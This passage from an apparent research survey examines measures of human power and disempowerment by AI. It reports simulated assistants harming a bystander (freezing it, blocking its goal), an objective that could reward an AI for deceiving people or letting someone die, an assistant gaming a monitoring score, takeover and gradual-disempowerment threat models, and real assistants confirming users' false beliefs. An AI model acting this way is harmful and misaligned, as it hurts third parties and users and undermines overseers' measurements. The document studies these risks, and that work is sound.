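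A second simulation had 125 agents moving like a flock of birds, each tending to match its neighbours' direction. Without further instructions, the whole flock turned the same way, and each agent lost most of its control over its own direction. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. The researchers then used a flock of 100 in which all the other agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader moved against the rest, while the others lined up with one another and lost their own freedom of direction. The objective counted only the leader's empowerment, not the others' losses.

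### When an assistant helps one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves one user can also overlook its effects on other people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how such an assistant affects a bystander. They generated 400 layouts of a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each walked to a goal square, and whenever one arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The assistant could move boxes out of the way. It learned either to raise the user's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander.

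They measured the bystander's effective empowerment throughout each run and compared it with a run in which the assistant acted at random. If the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant, they counted the layout as disempowerment. The table shows how often this happened in the 100 layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
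|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways:

- An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run.
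- One that could also pull them built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it.
- One that could move boxes from a distance left a bystander shut in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander brought the user nothing.
- One that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

Yang and colleagues suggest that goal inference led to so much freezing because the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it gave less reason to freeze anyone.

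The 27% may also be low partly because the comparison is with an assistant that acts at random, which will sometimes freeze the bystander too. This low standard makes the 96% more striking, because the assistant that inferred goals nearly always left the bystander worse off than the random one did. The percentages also don't measure how much empowerment the bystander lost. The study counts any drop, however small, so if training had only moved the bystander's empowerment up or down by chance, about half the layouts would have qualified. The specific cases of blocking and freezing are better evidence of a real problem than the 43% and 49% in the first row.

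The study also includes a theorem, which does little more than add up the bystander's gains and losses. If the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than a random assistant would, and the resulting losses exceed whatever the bystander gains elsewhere, then the bystander loses overall. The theorem does clarify that the layout alone doesn't determine the result, since an assistant may have many chances to help one person at another's expense and not take them.

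As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, and the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know which actions each of them can take, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each person.

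### Adding up people's power

A plain sum also allows the assistant to take power from one person whenever another gains more. If the user goes from 3 bits to 5 and the bystander from 2 to 1, the total rises from 5 bits to 6. To prevent such trades, Heitzig and Potham combine the powers of all the people h in a different way:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here $I_h$ is each person's goal-attainment power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people who have 4 bits between them score as follows:

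| Their powers | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 1/16 + 1 = 17/16 | −0.09 |

Someone with little power adds a large number to the sum, which lowers P. In the example of the user and the bystander, P falls from 1.42 to 0.91, so an AI with this objective would not make the trade.

The formula follows from axioms much like those for one person's power. Neutrality and independence, applied to people instead of goals, make the ranking depend on a sum of some function of each person's bits. A delay that shrinks everyone's chances by the same factor subtracts the same number of bits from each person, and the axioms require that this not change the ranking. Only three kinds of function meet this requirement: linear functions, which ignore how power is distributed, growing exponentials, which favour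 concentrating it, and decaying exponentials. Requiring that a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P leaves only the decaying exponential.

A transfer of one bit can involve very unequal numbers of options. If one person drops from 10 bits to 9 so that another can rise from 1 bit to 2, the first goes from 1,024 sure options to 512 and the second from two to four. Under the formula, this is an improvement. The trade-off is less extreme between people with similar power. With ξ = 1, a person with k sure options adds 1/k to the sum, so losing one option adds about 1/k². In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham calculate that when k is large, an AI could make up for this loss by giving two more options to someone else with k options, or five more to someone with 2k.

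### Protecting a person's last bit

The formula gives special protection to a person's last choice between two options. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each. Each contributes $2^{-\xi}$, so the sum is $(k+1)2^{-\xi}$. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes $2^0=1$. However much the other k gain, their contributions can't fall below 0, so the new sum is always greater than 1. No gain to the others can therefore make up for the loss if the old sum was at most 1:

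$$(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}\le 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

Setting ξ = 1 protects a person against one other person, ξ = 2 against three, and ξ = 10 against 1,023. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 and compared the result to minimal individual rights. This right is weak, however, because the AI may take one person's last bit if two other people each go from 1 bit to slightly more than 2.

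Protecting one person against everybody else on Earth would require a ξ of about 33, which makes the formula extreme in the other direction. The AI would then be willing to reduce eight billion people from 5 bits of power to just over 2 in order to raise one person from 1 bit to 1.1. The axioms require only that ξ be positive, so choosing its value is a moral decision about how much the many may lose to benefit one person.

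### Time and uncertainty

An AI's actions also affect how much power people have later, and the AI can't be sure what will happen. Heitzig and Potham use the same kind of sum twice more to get long-term power L:

$$X=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_r^{k}\,2^{-\eta P_k},\qquad L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[X^{\rho}\right]$$

Here $P_k$ is the value of P after k steps, so X covers the present and all later times. The AI's discount factor is $\gamma_r$, and η (eta) determines how strongly the AI prefers steady power to fluctuating power. With η = 1 and no discounting, a P of 2 today and 2 tomorrow scores 1, while 3 today and 1 tomorrow scores 0.68, just as for two people.

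The average covers all possible outcomes, and ρ (rho) determines how averse the AI is to uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether P is 1 or 3 for a single period. With η = 1, this is as good as a certain P of 1.68 if ρ = 1, but only as good as a certain 1.33 if ρ = 3. Setting ρ to 1 also lets a computer calculate L by working backwards from the end.

Because the formula sums over people first and times second, it can't distinguish taking turns from lasting inequality. Suppose that on each of two days one person has 3 bits and another has 1. P is the same on both days whether or not they swap places on the second. Heitzig and Potham also describe the opposite order, which first calculates each person's lifetime power. With ξ = 2, η = 1 and no discounting, this gives 0.36 with swapping and −0.09 without. They prefer their original order mainly for practical reasons, such as having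 a figure for humanity's power at each moment, which helps when comparing generations.

### Why the AI maximises only softly

The AI favours actions with a higher expected L but doesn't always take the best one, which leaves some room for errors in the model or the measure. An action worth one bit more than another is $2^{\beta}$ times as likely to be chosen. A delay lowers the value of every action by the same number of bits, so it doesn't change the odds between them. According to Heitzig and Potham, this discourages the AI from disempowering people even in the far future, although its discount factor still makes later power count for less.

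But soft choice helps only against small errors. If the AI overestimates a harmful action by 10 bits and β is 1, that action becomes about 1,000 times as likely relative to the others. A low β also makes the AI likely to choose a poor action when there are many of them. With one good action and 1,000 others that are each 5 bits worse, the AI chooses the good one only 3% of the time when β is 1, but almost always when β is 5.

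Heitzig and Potham used a β of 5 in their 2025 experiment, in which a locked door separated a simulated human from her goal. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know the goal learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment included only one human, so it didn't test how the robot would divide power among several.

### Dividing resources

An AI that divides money or other resources between two people will usually split them equally. This holds when each person's power in bits rises in proportion to what she gets, or more slowly. Heitzig and Potham note an exception for resources whose benefits grow fast enough as a person gets more. Suppose two patients need the same medicine, ten doses are available, and a patient needs all ten to gain 5 bits. An equal split leaves both at 0 bits, so with ξ = 1, P is −1. Giving all ten to one patient raises P to −0.04,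 and most people would probably agree with that choice. The exception is more worrying for a resource such as control of a large company, which lets people who already have a lot of it gain ever more power.

### The AI's own power

The objective doesn't count the AI's own power, so it doesn't prevent the AI from gaining more power than the people it helps, as in the earlier example of research that only the AI can understand. Heitzig and Potham reply that this may not be a problem if human power is rising too. The experiments with POWER partly support this, since the human benefited from the AI's freedom when the two had the same reward function. But they don't support it if the AI's objective leaves out something people care about, and people may be unable to correct the objective once the AI has more power than they do.

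A partial remedy is to have the AI assume that it may break down. Suppose it can run a town's water supply, which gives a resident 10 bits of power while the AI is working and 1 bit when it isn't. Or it can teach the residents to run the supply, which gives her 8 bits whether or not the AI is working. With ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, the AI chooses to teach if it expects to be broken down more than about 0.6% of the time. This reduces people's dependence on the AI, but doesn't limit what it can do while it is working.

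### Misleading people about one another

The AI may also gain by deceiving people. In the earlier example of two people who cooperate only because each falsely believes that the other won't, the deception raises P from −3.3 to −1.8 with ξ = 1. A binding agreement to cooperate would give both people the same chances without deception, but the formula doesn't score it any higher. The proposed penalty for false expectations would have to exceed the AI's gain from deception, which is 1.5 bits here and will be different in every case.

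### Who counts as a person

Every person adds a positive number to the sum, so each new person lowers P unless she is all-powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a P of 1. Adding a third person with 2 bits lowers P to 0.42, while removing one of the original two instead raises it to 2. An AI that counted only living people could therefore raise P by letting someone die.

The formal model avoids this by using a fixed list of people. Someone who dies stays on the list with very little power, so her death lowers P. But a fixed list needs a rule for people who haven't been born. If they join the list at birth, the AI has a reason to prevent births. If everyone who might ever live is on the list from the start with little power, the AI has a reason to create as many of them as it can. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human,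 and point out that theories of welfare have similar problems.

Adding moments has the same effect as adding people. With a constant P of 2, η = 1 and no discounting, a one-period future scores 2 and a four-period future scores 0. The AI would prefer the world to end early, unless the modeller represents the end as a lasting state in which everyone has very little power. Heitzig and Potham do something like this in their model of the destroy button, where the AI's destruction is a state that repeats forever.

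### Power over others and collective power

The formula has no term for the power that people have over one another. Suppose a guard can lock a resident's door, but would do so for only one in a hundred of the goals the guard might have. The resident's chance of reaching each goal outside falls to 99%, which lowers her power by about 0.03 bits with an exponent of 2. This result hardly reflects her dependence on the guard's goodwill, because the formula uses how the guard would probably act, not what the guard could do. This is the exercise fallacy again, applied to relations between people. Heitzig and Potham leave the study of people's ability to influence others' power to future research.

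The formula also omits what people can do only as a group. Suppose a million and one people vote on whether to build a bridge, and each is equally likely to want either result. A single vote almost never decides the outcome, so each voter's chance of getting the result she wants is about 50.04%. With the two results as the goals and an exponent of 2, each voter has −0.998 bits of power. If an AI cancelled the vote and announced that the town would build the bridge, each person would be certain to get the bridge if she wanted it and certain not to get her way if she didn't, so her power would be 0 bits. P would rise by almost one bit, even though the townspeople had lost their only way to influence the decision.

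In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring the power of groups as well as individuals. A group containing most of the voters could guarantee either result, so it would have 1 bit of power before the AI cancelled the vote and 0 bits afterwards. This is difficult to apply because twenty people can form more than a million groups, and someone would have to decide which ones count and predict how well their members would work together.

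## Measuring human disempowerment

When the AI cancelled the vote on the bridge, the townspeople lost their say in a single day. They could also lose it slowly, if the town kept voting but the council left a few more decisions to an AI system each year, until the votes no longer settled anything important. Writers on AI risk distinguish these as *sudden* and *gradual* disempowerment. They usually picture the sudden kind as a takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, while the gradual kind doesn't require a seizure. The two can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of small disruptions that weakens society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe.

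A gradual loss is harder to detect. Suppose a person's chance of reaching each of her goals shrinks by 1% a year. With an exponent of 2, her goal-attainment power falls by about 0.03 bits a year, which errors in the model of her behaviour could easily hide. After 50 years she has lost 1.45 bits. A monitor that compares each year only with the one before could miss the trend, so it needs a fixed starting point. But people's goals change over 50 years, and a list of goals drawn up at the start would leave out much of what they want by the end.

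### What a takeover would take from people

Most arguments about takeover are meant to show that AI systems might gain vast power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that they will, and that they won't care about human flourishing, and asks whether people would then lose power. Bales rejects the simple argument that people must lose power because one party can gain it only if another loses it, on the grounds that this confuses two senses of "power". The premise is true of illegitimate power *over* someone, which always has a victim. But instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power *to* do things, and others can gain from that. For example, a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer also enables the patients to do more.

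The case for disempowerment therefore needs further steps, and these differ for three kinds of loss. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but doesn't dominate them. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

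AI systems might want to control people in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that these motives apply only to systems of middling ability. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. If AI improves steadily, some systems should pass through this "Goldilocks zone". But the zone may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be too capable to benefit from doing so. Even inside the zone, trade may take fewer resources than force, as it often does between countries. People would fight back, perhaps with the help of AI systems they still controlled.

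AI systems could also disempower people just by taking resources that people need. This risk doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, but it does depend on the systems' goals. A stock-trading system that has to advise on one trade within the next minute needs few resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or scale, might never have enough. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will have goals of the second kind.

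In Bales's most unusual case, people keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons that make an attack too risky. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened, though daily life might be excellent. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves it somewhat open whether it is also disempowerment. He finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have unbounded goals, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

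### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that requires none of these conditions. The paper starts from the observation that governments, economies and cultures currently serve people fairly well, and it gives two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers, so neither can neglect people entirely without harming itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society so far.

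If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies and governments need people less. People's deliberate control also weakens, because without wages they have little to spend, and a government that doesn't depend on its citizens has less reason to heed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another, because economic power can be used to gain political influence, and vice versa. This can happen even if each company or ministry acts sensibly by its own standards and no AI system seeks power for its own sake.

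Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they eventually can't secure what they need to live.

The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe threatens three safeguards they consider: people noticing what is happening and coordinating to stop it, constitutional checks, and government redistribution of the wealth. A country or company that keeps people in charge may fall behind competitors that don't, and redistribution works only while the state is still accountable to the people who would receive the money.

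Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In these scenarios, every feedback loop makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they *expect* a technology to do, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Jedlička therefore thinks major social conflict may come before AI has replaced anyone, and calls this kind of break a "social singularity".

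The timing of such a conflict would matter, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. If opposition comes early, people will still have the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose later. But Jedlička's argument widens the range of possible futures without showing that the opposition would win. His list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which could just as well make a bad arrangement permanent.

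### Losses that an ability measure would miss

Goal-attainment power would register some of these losses much better than others.

| What happens | Effect on a person's goal-attainment power |
|---|---|
| She can no longer get food, housing or work | Falls sharply |
| AI systems could control her but are not expected to | Hardly changes |
| Humanity loses its say over civilisation, but daily life stays good | Hardly changes |
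| Her wealth doubles while AI systems' wealth grows a thousandfold | Probably rises |
| She lives on payments from a government that no longer needs her | Falls only if the model predicts that the payments may stop |

The measure therefore tracks incapacitation. It misses much of domination, as in the example of the guard who could lock a resident's door, and much of disenfranchisement, as in the example of the vote on the bridge. Measuring the power of groups would capture more disenfranchisement if the list of goals included some about the direction of society.

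Humanity's power as a group is also hard to measure. A measure that assumes perfect choices would stay high until it was too late, because a perfect agent in humanity's position could see the danger coming and stop it in time. Basing the measure on realistic behaviour instead requires predicting how well people will organise, and Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about this.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring the economy, culture and politics with separate indicators, such as AI's share of GDP. Such an indicator would capture the relative loss in the fourth row of the table, but it couldn't show whether people could do less than before.

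### A measure for usage logs

Measuring goal-attainment power requires a model of what a person would do if she pursued goals she may not have. The operator of a deployed AI system usually has only records of what users did. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derived a second lower bound on goal revelation, which is how much events reveal about the goal someone was pursuing. Unlike their first bound, this one allows for sessions that meet several goals.

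Suppose an assistant books train journeys. Its operator lists eight things a traveller might want, such as the lowest fare, the fastest journey or no changes, and travellers are equally likely to want each. Two numbers are enough for the calculation:

- P is the share of sessions in which the traveller gets what she wanted.
- K is the average number of goals on the list that a session meets, whether or not she wanted them.

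If a typical booking meets two of the eight goals, a goal picked at random has a 25% chance of being one of them. If travellers get what they want 80% of the time, that can't be a coincidence, and the bookings must depend on what they want. With N goals on the list, the bound turns the gap between the two rates into bits:

$$\text{Rev}\;\ge\;P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N}+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

With P = 0.8 and K/N = 0.25, this is 0.8 × log₂ 3.2 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.267, or 0.96 bits. The inequality holds because reducing a whole session to one yes-or-no answer, whether it met the goal, can only discard information. With K fixed at 2, other success rates give:

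| Travellers who get what they want | Guaranteed goal revelation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 bits |
| 80% | 0.96 bits |
| 40% | 0.08 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.10 bits |
| 0% | 0.42 bits |

If success fell from 80% to 40% over several years, the bound would fall by more than nine-tenths, which would be a clear warning. But the bound rises again if success falls below 25%, the chance rate. An assistant that never gives travellers what they want still scores 0.42 bits, because an observer who sees which two goals a booking meets can infer that the traveller wanted one of the other six (log₂(8/6) = 0.42). An assistant with a 10% success rate scores higher than one with 40%. The operator must therefore also check that the success rate is above chance.

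Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the bound for monitoring, not training, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. This could happen in the booking example if the assistant avoids fast trains whenever a traveller asks for a cheap one. Doing so can lower K from 2 to 1 while P stays at 80%, which raises the score from 0.96 to 1.72 bits. Yet travellers get what they asked for no more often than before, and they lose benefits they used to get by accident. An assistant that deliberately thwarted everyone could also earn some reward.

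The bound has weaknesses as a monitor too. The operator has to know what each user wanted and which goals each session met, and errors in these labels become errors in the score. The bound also assumes that all goals are equally likely. If every traveller wanted the lowest fare and always got it, along with one other goal, the formula would give 2 bits, although an observer would learn nothing from the bookings, since everyone's goal was already known. The operator would have to weight the sessions so that each goal counted equally. Logs also contain only the goals that people still pursue. If disappointed users stop asking for difficult things, the success rate goes up, which is the problem of adaptive preferences again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have not yet applied the bound to real logs.

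### Studies of AI assistants

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of disempowerment in real AI use, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study defines disempowerment differently. A person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

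A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that the authorities are stalking him, declaring someone's partner a narcissist, and writing every message in a courtship. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match, so the rates are approximate.

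Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Some conversations also showed signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something later may never tell Claude.

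In a second sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It was well below average where they had acted against their values.

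These ratings matter because developers use human preferences to train models. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing its highest-scoring answer from up to 32 did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. Training on such preferences may therefore not remove the behaviour.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested assistants with simulated users instead. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by acting in one's environment, which sounds much like power. What they score, however, is how the assistant behaves. One language model wrote 500 test messages for each of six behaviours, and another graded the replies of 25 assistants, deducting points from a maximum of 10. The average scores, as percentages, were:

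| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
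| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or a personal adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information | 24.2% |

No developer's models scored well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. Their scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90% for Claude 3.5 models to 13% for Claude Sonnet 4. All 25 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores don't describe current assistants.

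The benchmark also depends on debatable judgements about what supports agency. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, one person's ratings had an agreement of only 0.32 with the average of the others, where 1 would be perfect. The grading model's agreement with the average human rating was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a target for developers.

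Some of the six behaviours would also affect goal-attainment power. An assistant that steers everyone towards money makes unusual goals harder to reach, and a user who learns how to solve a problem can do more without the assistant. Clarifying questions help only up to a point, since each one takes time. Whether the assistant defers important decisions may not affect the user's power at all. If it recommends quitting a job, she is just as able to stay, however much she relies on its advice.

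### Keeping every option

Under some definitions but not others, a person can keep every option and still be disempowered. Sharma and colleagues hold that this is possible because situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower her in three ways, and the formulas for power treat each one differently.

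It could convince her that the forest is worthless scrubland. Empowerment and POWER would stay the same, as they did when someone secretly swapped the wires of two buttons. Goal-attainment power would fall if the model of her behaviour included the false belief. She might then support the development even if her goal were to protect endangered species.

An AI assistant could draft a public comment that doesn't reflect a user's views, and she could send it because she is short of time, even though she could have written her own. Her goal-attainment power falls if the model predicts that she will usually send whatever the assistant drafts, but a single bad draft barely affects it.

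Or it could pressure her into caring more about jobs than about forests. None of the measures detects this, because only her goal has changed. One possible repair to goal-attainment power is to measure how often people reach the goal they *started* with. Suppose that in Room A an assistant talks three out of four people who want outcome 1 into wanting outcome 2. With an exponent of 2, the ordinary score stays at 1 bit, but the revised score falls to log₂(1/16 + 1), or 0.09 bits. However, the revised score would fall just as far if the assistant had given them excellent reasons to change their minds. Telling persuasion from manipulation requires a judgement about which values are really a person's own, and the formulas for power don't include one.

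Conversely, a prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values is not situationally disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition, although she can reach very few goals. They also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering if people can manage without it, and give the example of navigating by the stars now that GPS exists. An ability measure would count that loss to the extent that GPS might fail.

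Over time, a person who acts on distorted beliefs or on values that aren't her own may still end up with fewer options, for instance by ending a good relationship on an assistant's advice. Sharma and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to whole societies. Before people compete with AI systems directly, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win, and the people in them mostly pass on what the assistant writes, important work may stop reflecting human values even while people still hold all the jobs. Measures of ability might not show any loss until people began to lose the jobs too.
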